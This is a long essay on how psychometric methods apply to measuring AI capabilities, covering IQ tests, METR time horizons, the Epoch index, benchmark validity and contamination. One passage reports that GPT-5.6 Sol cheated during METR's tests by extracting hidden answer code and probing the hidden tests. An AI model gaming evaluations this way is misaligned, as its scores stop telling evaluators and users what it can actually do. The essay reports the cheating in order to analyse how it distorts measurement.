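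The test has 35 visual pattern puzzles. If they cover IQs from 60 to 150, each puzzle is worth two or three points on average, so the gap between 145 and 141 may be only one or two puzzles. A score of 33 out of 35 has a standard error of about 1.4 puzzles, so the leaders are effectively tied. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* describes an earlier TrackingAI score as an average of seven runs. Averaging reduces the variation between runs but doesn't make up for having only 35 puzzles.

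CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reports an IQ of 150 for that model instead of 145. Taken literally, this moves the model from the top one in 740 people to the top one in 2,300, though the difference may again come from only one or two puzzles.

At best, a score of 145 means that a model solved about as many of these puzzles as a person who scores 145 on them. It doesn't show that the model reasons better than 739 people out of 740. Models that can't read images get the puzzles described in words, which is a different task, and if a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask again up to ten times. One type of puzzle is also a narrow basis for an IQ, whereas the WAIS-5 combines seven subtests. Human norms apply to a model only if the test works the same way for models and people, and a model has no age, so it has no natural comparison group. TrackingAI's scores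 are useful for a rough comparison of models that took the test in the same form.

In May 2026 a website called AI IQ used a more indirect method, converting models' scores on ordinary benchmarks to IQs. Doing this properly requires data on how a representative sample of people score on those benchmarks, which hardly any benchmark has. Without it, someone has to decide which benchmark score corresponds to an IQ of 130. On graduate-level chemistry questions, a person of average intelligence and a very bright one who never studied chemistry would both be guessing, so their scores couldn't support such a conversion. The site's numbers can rank models, but the benchmark scores already do that, and the comparison with people implied by the IQ label needs separate evidence.

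Google DeepMind has proposed giving the same tests to a representative sample of adults, which would supply real norms for its ten faculties. Norms based only on other models would not require a human sample, but they would go out of date in months instead of decades.

### Linking one test to another

A scale used for many years has to keep working when the test changes. Schools need such a scale to follow a child's progress from year to year, because a test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds. Test makers put the results of different tests on one scale through a process called linking. They either include some of the same items in two tests or have some people take both.

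The table shows how linking works when some AI models have taken both of two benchmarks. The scores are invented.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Place on a common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| V (oldest) | 20% | not taken | 0 |
| W | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| X | 80% | 50% | 2 |
| Y | 94% | 80% | 3 |
| Z (newest) | not taken | 94% | 4 |

Models W, X and Y took both benchmarks. Model W's odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 on A and 1 to 4 on B. For X they are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, and for Y about 16 to 1 and 4 to 1. All three models have odds about four times higher on A, so B is harder by a fixed amount, which we use as the unit of the scale. That places Z four units above V, although the two never took the same test. We can also predict that Z would have odds of 64 to 1 on A, or a score of about 98%.

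The prediction holds only if the gap between the benchmarks is the same for every model. If Y's developer had trained it on questions like those in A, its score on A would be too high, and B would look harder than it is. Every later model tested only on B would then be rated too highly. Errors also build up when a scale relies on a long chain of comparisons, because each one adds its own error.

Linking by common items works similarly. If ten questions appear in both a students' test and a benchmark for AI models, the analyst can use the two sets of difficulty estimates to convert one scale to the other. This assumes that the questions are equally hard for a student and a model of equal ability, which the Weizmann chemistry results make doubtful.

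### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a large-scale version of this method. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty where the same models were tested on several of them. The index's method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put models and benchmarks on a single scale so that progress could be tracked after individual benchmarks became too easy.

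The formula is the two-parameter IRT curve with whole benchmarks in place of items:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which work like an item's difficulty and discrimination. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together, using only benchmark scores, not a model's size or release date. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are little help in placing a model on the scale.

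A benchmark's slope strongly affects how well it separates models. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. A model has to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. Like a sharp test item, ARC-AGI separates models near 145 well and models far above it poorly. By the formula, moving from 160 to 167 raises a model's expected score from 96% to 99% on ARC-AGI, but from 76% to 85% on WeirdML.

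Epoch set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Every other model has a 90% interval for its position relative to these two. Epoch put GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, at 142.3. In September 2026, it put GPT-6 Astra at 167. A model's score can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if its own results haven't changed.

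These numbers look like IQs, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks. But the ECI scale isn't based on a human norm group, so GPT-5's 150 doesn't show how it ranks among people. Epoch says a single score is meaningful only in comparison with others. The index also has only one dimension, so a model that is excellent in one field may get a low score. If developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, the ECI will overestimate those models' ability.

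### Human working time as a ruler

Readers can't tell from an ECI of 160 what a model can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert, a unit anyone can understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning or computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results to predict the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve.

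Suppose that each doubling of a task's length halves a model's odds of success, and that the model's 50% horizon is 12 hours. Its odds are 2 to 1 on six-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on three-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is three hours. If the same pattern held for shorter tasks, its 99% horizon would be seven minutes.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to headlines based on the 50% horizon because of the gap between these figures. He considers 50% a low bar. His objection is fair if readers take the figure to mean that a model can be trusted with 12-hour jobs. However, evaluators can't simply switch to a 99% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

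A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task either. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model.

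Although the scale describes tasks, its unit comes from a sample of people. METR's professionals average about five years of experience, and most attended a leading university. They lack an employee's background knowledge of each project, so they probably take longer than an employee would. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample very small and biased. If these professionals are twice as slow as the experts a reader has in mind, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the trend.

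Such an error is most likely in the longest tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

### When the tasks run out

A test has a ceiling if it can't measure how far an examinee's ability exceeds its hardest items. Someone who solves all 35 Mensa puzzles might have solved 40 or 100 harder ones. In IRT, the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite, so analysts have to rely on assumptions about how ability is distributed. Floors cause the same problem when an examinee fails every item.

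Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the ceiling of METR's test in 2026 by solving some of its hardest tasks. METR estimates a model's horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls below 50%, so the test must include tasks the model can't do. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated this model's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model might have been slightly better than its predecessors or far ahead of them. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable on that set of tasks.

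Marcus replies that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure an 80% horizon. He is right, because that horizon depends more on shorter tasks, and METR has more of those. Using the 80% horizon postpones the problem until models can reliably do the long tasks too.

Because so few long tasks are informative, a single scoring decision can change the result greatly. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it added code to its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

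| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so there was almost no data to constrain the curve at that end.

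A human examinee caught cheating usually has to retake the test, because nobody knows how they would have done honestly. METR had the same problem scoring the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have solved the tasks properly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

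METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), relying on a report by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

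Longer tasks raise the ceiling for only one kind of work. In one of METR's new tests, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such results would be hard to place on a scale of hours, because a designer can spend a month on an evaluation that turns out to be useless.

### Rating what each question demands

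METR's scale reduces everything that makes a task hard to one number, while ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels) uses 18 numbers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) defines a scale for each kind of demand a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of natural science. The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. For spatial reasoning, copying text is level 0, predicting where a ball thrown in a light wind will land is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complicated machine is level 5. On most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to primary school and level 5 to graduate study.

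An AI model then rated questions from existing benchmarks on every scale, and the researchers compared some of its ratings with people's. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version had 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and 289,944 ratings.

To measure a model's logical reasoning, the researchers take the questions that demand logical reasoning at least as much as any other ability. They plot the model's success rate against the level of logical reasoning required and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. Repeating this for each ability gives a profile of 18 scores, each tied to a description of what the model can do. Adding a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones, whereas it can in the ECI.

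The ratings also help predict whether a particular AI model will answer a question correctly. The researchers trained a program to make this prediction from the question's demands and how hard its answer is to guess. The program predicted results well on new questions, and on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of its training. Other methods were about as good on familiar material but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes questions hard for AI models. The unfamiliar benchmarks were still sets of written questions, so the result doesn't extend to work that takes many steps.

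ADeLe has a ceiling too, because its first set of questions has none above level 5, although its scales have no upper limit. The strongest of the 21 models with published profiles already score above 5 on some scales, but those scores are extrapolated from how consistently the models answer questions that are too easy for them. The questions are all in text, without images or tools, and the profiles don't include Anthropic's Claude models.

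Measuring one demand at a time can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 physics, and a model is brilliant at mathematics but knows no physics. It fails because of the physics, but the question counts only towards the score for the higher demand, so the failure lowers the model's mathematics score and leaves its physics score unchanged. The profile may therefore look too even for models with very uneven abilities, which are the ones it should help with most.

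### Whether equal steps are equal

People who say that AI progress has doubled in speed assume that a step of a given size represents the same amount of change anywhere on the scale. That assumption holds for length and weight, but it is much harder to establish for ability, which nobody can measure directly.

An IQ score is basically a rank. Moving from 100 to 115 takes someone past 34 in every 100 people, while moving from 130 to 145 takes them past only two. Both steps are 15 points because test publishers fit the ranks to a bell curve. Nobody has shown that the two steps require the same increase in reasoning ability.

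Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight, and on WeirdML by a little over two, wherever the model starts. But an analyst could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust the formula to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The data therefore determine the order of the models but can't show which spacing is right.

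METR's time horizons, measured in hours, are close to a real example of a stretched scale. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. Suppose three models have ECIs of 130, 140 and 150, and the weakest has a horizon of one hour. The others would then have horizons of 4 and 16 hours. The two gains are equal on the ECI, while in hours the second is four times as large as the first. The models rank in the same order on both scales, but progress appears to speed up only when it is measured in hours.

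The spacing of a scale affects claims about acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review, published in November 2026, of Anthropic's internal data. On the company's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in the data but not the choice of scale. If points near the top of the index take less extra ability than points lower down, part of the measured speed-up comes from the spacing, while if they take more, the true speed-up is larger than measured. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

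The descriptions of ADeLe's levels make each level easier to interpret but don't make the steps between them equal. Nobody can say whether the step from primary-school to middle-school science is as large as the step from undergraduate to graduate science. One of its scales, Volume, avoids this by using human working time, with each level about ten times as long as the one below. But as with METR's scale, equal ratios of time need not correspond to equal differences in ability.

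Forecasters don't need each step on a scale to represent the same gain in ability, as long as the trend on that scale is regular. METR found that steady doubling fit the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a steady gain in hours. This is a reason to plot horizons in doublings, even though going from one minute to two may take a much smaller gain in ability than going from one week to two.

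## What scores predict, and how practice and leaked items weaken them

The psychologist who tested the man with 19 puzzles also wanted to claim that he would cope with a technical course. His place on a scale isn't enough to support that claim without a study that tests many applicants, lets them take the course, and checks whether the high scorers do better. An AI evaluator needs similar evidence to claim that a model with a high coding score will write code a company can use. A score that once predicted well can stop doing so if examinees practise on similar questions or get hold of the answers.

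### Testing a battery against outcomes

Psychologists use the term criterion for the outcome they want to predict, such as a course grade, a supervisor's rating or a salesperson's revenue. The correlation between test scores and the criterion is called the validity coefficient. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure the criterion months or years later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already do the job, which is quicker and far more common.

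The raw coefficient is usually too low, partly because the criterion contains error. If two supervisors rate the same worker differently, some of each rating is noise that no test can predict. To estimate the coefficient without this noise, researchers divide it by the square root of the criterion's reliability.

Range restriction also lowers the coefficient. An employer who hires only high scorers never finds out how the low scorers would have done, and correlations are smaller in a narrow group. The usual correction is:

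corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *U* is the standard deviation of all applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired.

Suppose the correlation between test scores and ratings among employees is 0.28, the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely as employees' scores (*U* = 1.5). Correcting for the unreliability of the ratings raises the coefficient to 0.36, and correcting for range raises it to 0.50. The corrections nearly double the coefficient without any new data, so it is very important that the reliability and *U* are right.

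A test also has to add to what the employer already knows, a gain psychologists call incremental validity. Suppose an employer uses structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. The interviews have a validity of 0.42, and an ability test has 0.31. If the two correlate at 0.3, the best combination has a validity of 0.46. If they correlate at 0.7, the combination has 0.42, so the test adds nothing. Many AI benchmarks may have little incremental validity, since Hardy and colleagues found that four of the six they analysed measured hardly anything beyond a general factor.

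### How one correction moved a famous result

In 1998 the American psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized decades of research on hiring. They estimated the correlation between general mental ability scores and job performance at 0.51, up from about 0.28 before corrections. Their paper received more than 6,500 citations over the next 25 years. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31.

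| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Most of the studies behind these averages didn't report how restricted their samples were, so earlier researchers applied the average restriction from the studies that did. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that this was a mistake because the figures came from predictive studies, in which the employer may have used the test to hire people and so restricted the range severely. About 80% of the studies were concurrent. Their employees had been hired in other ways, so their scores probably varied almost as much as those of applicants.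 Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound estimate of the restriction.

*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting concurrent studies and disputes the claim that ability tests are much less valid than researchers had thought. Another critic objects that leaving out a correction is also a subjective decision, and that the new estimate doesn't account for each job's complexity.

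People hired through interviews and qualifications probably differ less in ability than all applicants, so 0.31, which isn't corrected for this, may be somewhat too low. But 0.51 depends on a degree of restriction that nobody measured in most of the studies. Newer data may also point lower, since the 2023 paper lists a later estimate of 0.23.

Validity also varies widely between workplaces. By the 2022 figures, the validity of ability tests would be below 0.13 in about one setting in ten. The dispute matters less when employers combine methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged the validity of every possible combination of five common methods, and the new estimates lowered that average only from 0.51 to 0.47.

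The size of the estimate also matters for fairness, because Black applicants in the United States score lower on average than White applicants on ability tests. Employers had long believed that giving these tests less weight would make their predictions much worse. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* re-examines this trade-off between fairness and accuracy using the lower estimate.

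### What a coefficient of 0.3 is worth

A test with a validity of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance. The table shows how much such a test helps an employer who hires the highest scorers, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves and that half of all applicants would do the job well.

| Who gets hired | Chosen at random | Validity 0.23 | Validity 0.31 | Validity 0.51 |
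|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of scorers | 50% do well | 57% | 60% | 67% |
| Top fifth | 50% | 63% | 67% | 79% |
| Top tenth | 50% | 66% | 71% | 84% |

An employer who hires the top fifth of scorers on a test with a validity of 0.31 gets 67 good workers in every 100, compared with 50 by chance. That gain is valuable to a large organization such as the military, but much less reassuring to an individual applicant, because nearly a third of the people in the top tenth would still not do well. At that hiring rate, the difference between the 1998 and 2022 validity estimates amounts to 12 good workers in every 100.

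### From passing tests to acceptable code

In the new ranking, methods that resemble the job, such as work samples and job knowledge tests, predict job performance slightly better than general ability tests. This suggests that benchmarks made from real work should be the best guide to an AI model's usefulness. SWE-bench Verified is close to a work sample, since its problems come from real software projects. But its automatic tests check only whether the code works, while a project's maintainers also care whether it is readable and follows the project's conventions.

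METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing automatic tests with being accepted by a project's maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging means accepting it.) Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. On average, the models passed the automatic tests on 56% of the 95 problems each had attempted, but the maintainers would have merged a solution to only about 21%.

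Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect criterion too. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, which left an average gap of 24 percentage points. This adjustment resembles the correction for unreliable ratings and assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI and human changes equally often. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so sampling error in that figure alone could put the gap anywhere from about 18 to 30 points.

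Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found tests that rejected correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. METR found one such case among the 27 problems it checked, but the sample is so small that the true share could be as high as 19%. Counting these solutions as correct would narrow the gap.

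A benchmark that exaggerates every model's usefulness may still rank the models correctly, but five models are too few to tell. In one worrying comparison, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet the maintainers had many more complaints about the quality of GPT-5's code. A company choosing between the two by benchmark score would have treated them as equals.

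METR doesn't conclude that models are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a change after review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and as of late November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no repeat of the study with newer models.

A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), estimated how much work remains after a model passes the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks and passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed. Those four were still a useful start, because a person would have needed about 26 minutes to fix each one, while the tasks took the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

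### Research questions that nobody has published

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on work that has no automatic scoring. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent, a program that lets a model plan and carry out many steps by itself. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model's fees, and more money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

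The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Poor research decisions caused most of the problems. One agent planned up to 48 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas on the basis of small tests and spent less than half of their model budget. Their own automated reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later named, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

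In benchmarks of AI research, a model usually has to improve a known measure, such as the speed of training a small language model, and agents have beaten experts at some of these tasks. The study suggests that these results are a good guide to an agent's engineering skill but a poor guide to how well it chooses what to try and recognizes when to start again. However, the study covers only two questions, and the graders had already answered both in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The standard was also very high, since most people would fail the same test.

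Using ordinary peer review as the criterion would have hidden the graders' preferences but added noise. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. About half the variation in scores was subjective. If we treat that as a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect measure of a paper's quality would correlate at only 0.71 with one committee's scores. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances.

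### What a criterion study for AI would need

None of these studies reports a validity coefficient, because that requires scores and outcomes for many models. Twenty would be a bare minimum, since a correlation of 0.5 would still have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77. The models should also come from different families.

The choice of models affects the result as much as their number does. Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with useful work across a mixture of weak and strong models whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Among leading models with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the range formula gives a correlation of only 0.2, assuming the relationship is otherwise the same. A criterion study should therefore report the correlation for the models a customer would consider.

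The evaluators would have to choose the outcome in advance, such as the share of jobs a client accepts or the hours needed to repair the work. At least two people who don't know which model did the work should judge each job, so that the evaluators can estimate how reliable the judgements are. The jobs should be recent enough that no model has trained on them, and messy enough to resemble ordinary work. Witkin points out that no model in METR's original time-horizon study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

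The benchmark should also predict better than information already available, such as a model's release date or its place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. ADeLe's predictions of success on unfamiliar benchmarks are encouraging, but success on another benchmark isn't what people ultimately care about. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, want AI tests to predict outcomes of value to society, such as higher productivity and scientific advances. They admit that suitable criteria are hard to choose because people use AI for so many things.

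### Why practice raises scores

Scores predict less well if some examinees have raised theirs without improving the ability being tested. People usually do better the second time they take a test. In a 2007 review of 50 studies, John Hausknecht and colleagues put the average gain on ability tests at 0.26 standard deviations, or about four IQ points. The gains were larger when people took an identical test again or received coaching.

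Gignac and Szodorai describe several studies of the Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 pattern puzzles. In one, people took the test three times, about 45 days apart, and got about two more questions right at the later sittings. Other researchers found no improvement in the underlying reasoning. People had become familiar with the format, and eye-movement recordings suggested they had also found better test-taking strategies.

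Long practice can raise a test score enormously, but the gain hardly carries over to other tasks. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Two students who practised for around 250 hours reached 68 and 82, and one of them later reached 106. In another study, practising with digits didn't help people remember letters, and practising with digits on a screen didn't help with digits read aloud. A psychologist who took a practised span of 82 digits as evidence of an extraordinary memory would badly misjudge the person.

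If everyone gained four points, the ranking would stay the same and only the norms would be wrong. Unequal practice does more damage, because it moves people past others who are just as able. Coaching often has this effect, since only some families can afford it.

AI systems can practise on a much larger scale than people can. Gignac and Szodorai cite a review of AI systems built to solve matrix puzzles, which reported that developers train these systems specifically on such puzzles and consider the 60 items of a standard test too few for the purpose. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of a similar kind of practice by training a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. As the share of this data in its training rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from about 24% to 50% on a test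 built from the same site's questions.

Singh and colleagues also found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best score among them will be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. A person who could sit an exam 27 times and report only the best mark would have the same advantage.

### Stolen questions and leaked answers

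Examinees can also learn the actual questions before the test. In 2002 Educational Testing Service stopped giving the computer version of its GRE admissions test in China, South Korea and Taiwan, and went back to paper, after it found websites where examinees had posted questions from memory.

The nearest equivalent for AI models is contamination, in which benchmark questions or answers end up in the text a model trains on. This can happen by accident, since developers collect text from much of the internet. A model can also find answers during the test. In METR's 2025 study, the agent sometimes found the original developer's solution online, and METR excluded those runs.

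| Threat to human tests | AI counterpart | Defence for people | Defence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the same test again | Benchmark items in the training data | Parallel forms | Freshly written items |
| Coaching | Training on benchmark-like tasks | Unfamiliar types of item | Unannounced types of task |
| Stealing items | Finding or storing answers | Secure item pools, limits on each item's exposure | Private test sets, no internet access |
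| Knowing items in advance | Memorized items | Looking for fast or uneven success | Comparing old items with new or reworded ones |

Parallel forms protect against memorized answers, but test makers have to check that the forms are equally hard, as the makers of the WJ V did. AI evaluators need the same check to tell whether a model does better on an old benchmark than on new questions because the old questions leaked or because they are easier. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old benchmark and 70% on the new questions. If people who have seen neither set also score seven points lower on the new questions, most of the model's drop comes from difficulty, and contamination may explain at most about three points.

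In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K and checked that people found the two sets similarly hard. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models lost very little. Even the models with the largest drops still solved many of the new problems, so contamination had raised their scores but didn't account for most of their success.

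Leaked items can inflate a weaker model's score more than a stronger one's. Suppose 20% of the items have leaked and every model gets all of them right. A model that would otherwise score 60% will score 68%, while one that would otherwise score 90% will score 92%. The leak therefore makes the models look closer in ability than they are.

Question pools are harder to keep secret when testing AI than when testing people. An adaptive exam can limit how often each question appears, so someone who steals questions sees only a small part of the pool. But to test a model that runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send the developer every question. The set stays private only if the developer agrees not to keep the questions or train on them. Secrecy can also hide mistakes, because outsiders can't check the answer key. FrontierMath, in which Epoch AI found many errors, was mostly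 private.

Signs of cheating in people may not be reliable for models. Exam boards look for examinees who answer hard questions unusually fast, or who solve hard questions and miss easy ones. Models often show the second pattern without any leak, as the chatbots did on the Weizmann chemistry test. A better check is to change an item's names, numbers or wording while keeping the problem the same. A model should still succeed if it has learnt the method, but may repeat the original answer if it has only memorised it.

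Freshly written questions avoid most of these problems, but only the first time they are used. Kirgis and colleagues could be confident that neither agent would find the original results online. One of the two papers has since become public, so later models may train on it. To repeat the study, an evaluator has to find another unpublished paper and authors willing to spend days grading.

### Achievement and intelligence

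Gignac and Szodorai argue that practice and leakage affect what a score measures as well as its accuracy. They define intelligence as the greatest capacity to reach a new goal, through perception and thought in a person and through computation in an artificial system. They define achievement as what someone has learnt to do in a particular field through teaching or practice, and expertise as mastery of that field.

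Developers often train AI systems on the kinds of problem used to test them. Gignac and Szodorai therefore conclude that most systems have shown artificial achievement or expertise, with far less evidence of artificial intelligence. One of their examples is a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Its makers built in instructions for organizing the problem, whereas a human examinee would have to work out how to organize it alone.

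A student who spends a year learning chemistry and then passes an exam has still gained a skill. Gignac and Szodorai would agree, since they call achievement remarkable and describe medical licensing exams as achievement tests. But they argue that learnt performance doesn't show how someone will cope with a problem they haven't practised.

It therefore matters what the examinee learnt. A student who memorizes an answer key can answer only the questions on it. The student with a span of 82 digits has a real skill, but only with digits. Someone who has learnt chemistry can solve new chemistry problems, though perhaps not new legal ones. Testers can tell these cases apart by setting problems further and further from the practised material and seeing where performance breaks down. Contamination is a serious objection to a score only if performance breaks down almost immediately.

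The novelty requirement is also hard to apply strictly. Gignac and Szodorai use a vocabulary question as an example of objective scoring in an intelligence test. Nobody can work out what "ambiguous" means by reasoning alone, so answering it depends on earlier learning. They could reply that people pick up the word in ordinary life instead of studying for the test. But if the requirement only rules out training specifically for the test, a language model that learnt the word from general text would meet it too.

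Later results have weakened their 2024 conclusion. Even under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain as memorized answers. But the score isn't conclusive evidence of intelligence in their sense, because some of the games are public and developers can train models on similar ones.

Gignac and Szodorai also say the distinction matters because intelligence predicts success across many parts of life better than any particular achievement does. Within a single job, achievement seems to predict performance slightly better. Sackett and colleagues estimate that job performance correlates at 0.40 with job knowledge tests and at 0.31 with general ability tests. But knowledge tests work only for applicants who have already learnt the job. A company that wants an AI model to process insurance claims has little reason to care whether its skill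 came from training on claims, provided that it can handle new ones. If the company expects the work to change every month, it has much more reason to test the model on tasks unlike any it has practised.

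## Measuring people and AI systems working together

A company that uses an AI model to process insurance claims will often have its staff work with the model. Neither the model's benchmark results nor the employees' test scores show how well the staff and the model will perform together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI evaluators for concentrating on what systems achieve by themselves. Psychologists have some experience measuring joint performance, because they have given test batteries to groups of people.

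### Groups as examinees

In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues asked whether groups have anything like the general factor found in individuals. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on a battery of shared tasks. They brainstormed, solved matrix puzzles, judged a moral dilemma, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. A second study tested 152 groups of two to five people, bringing the total to 699 participants.

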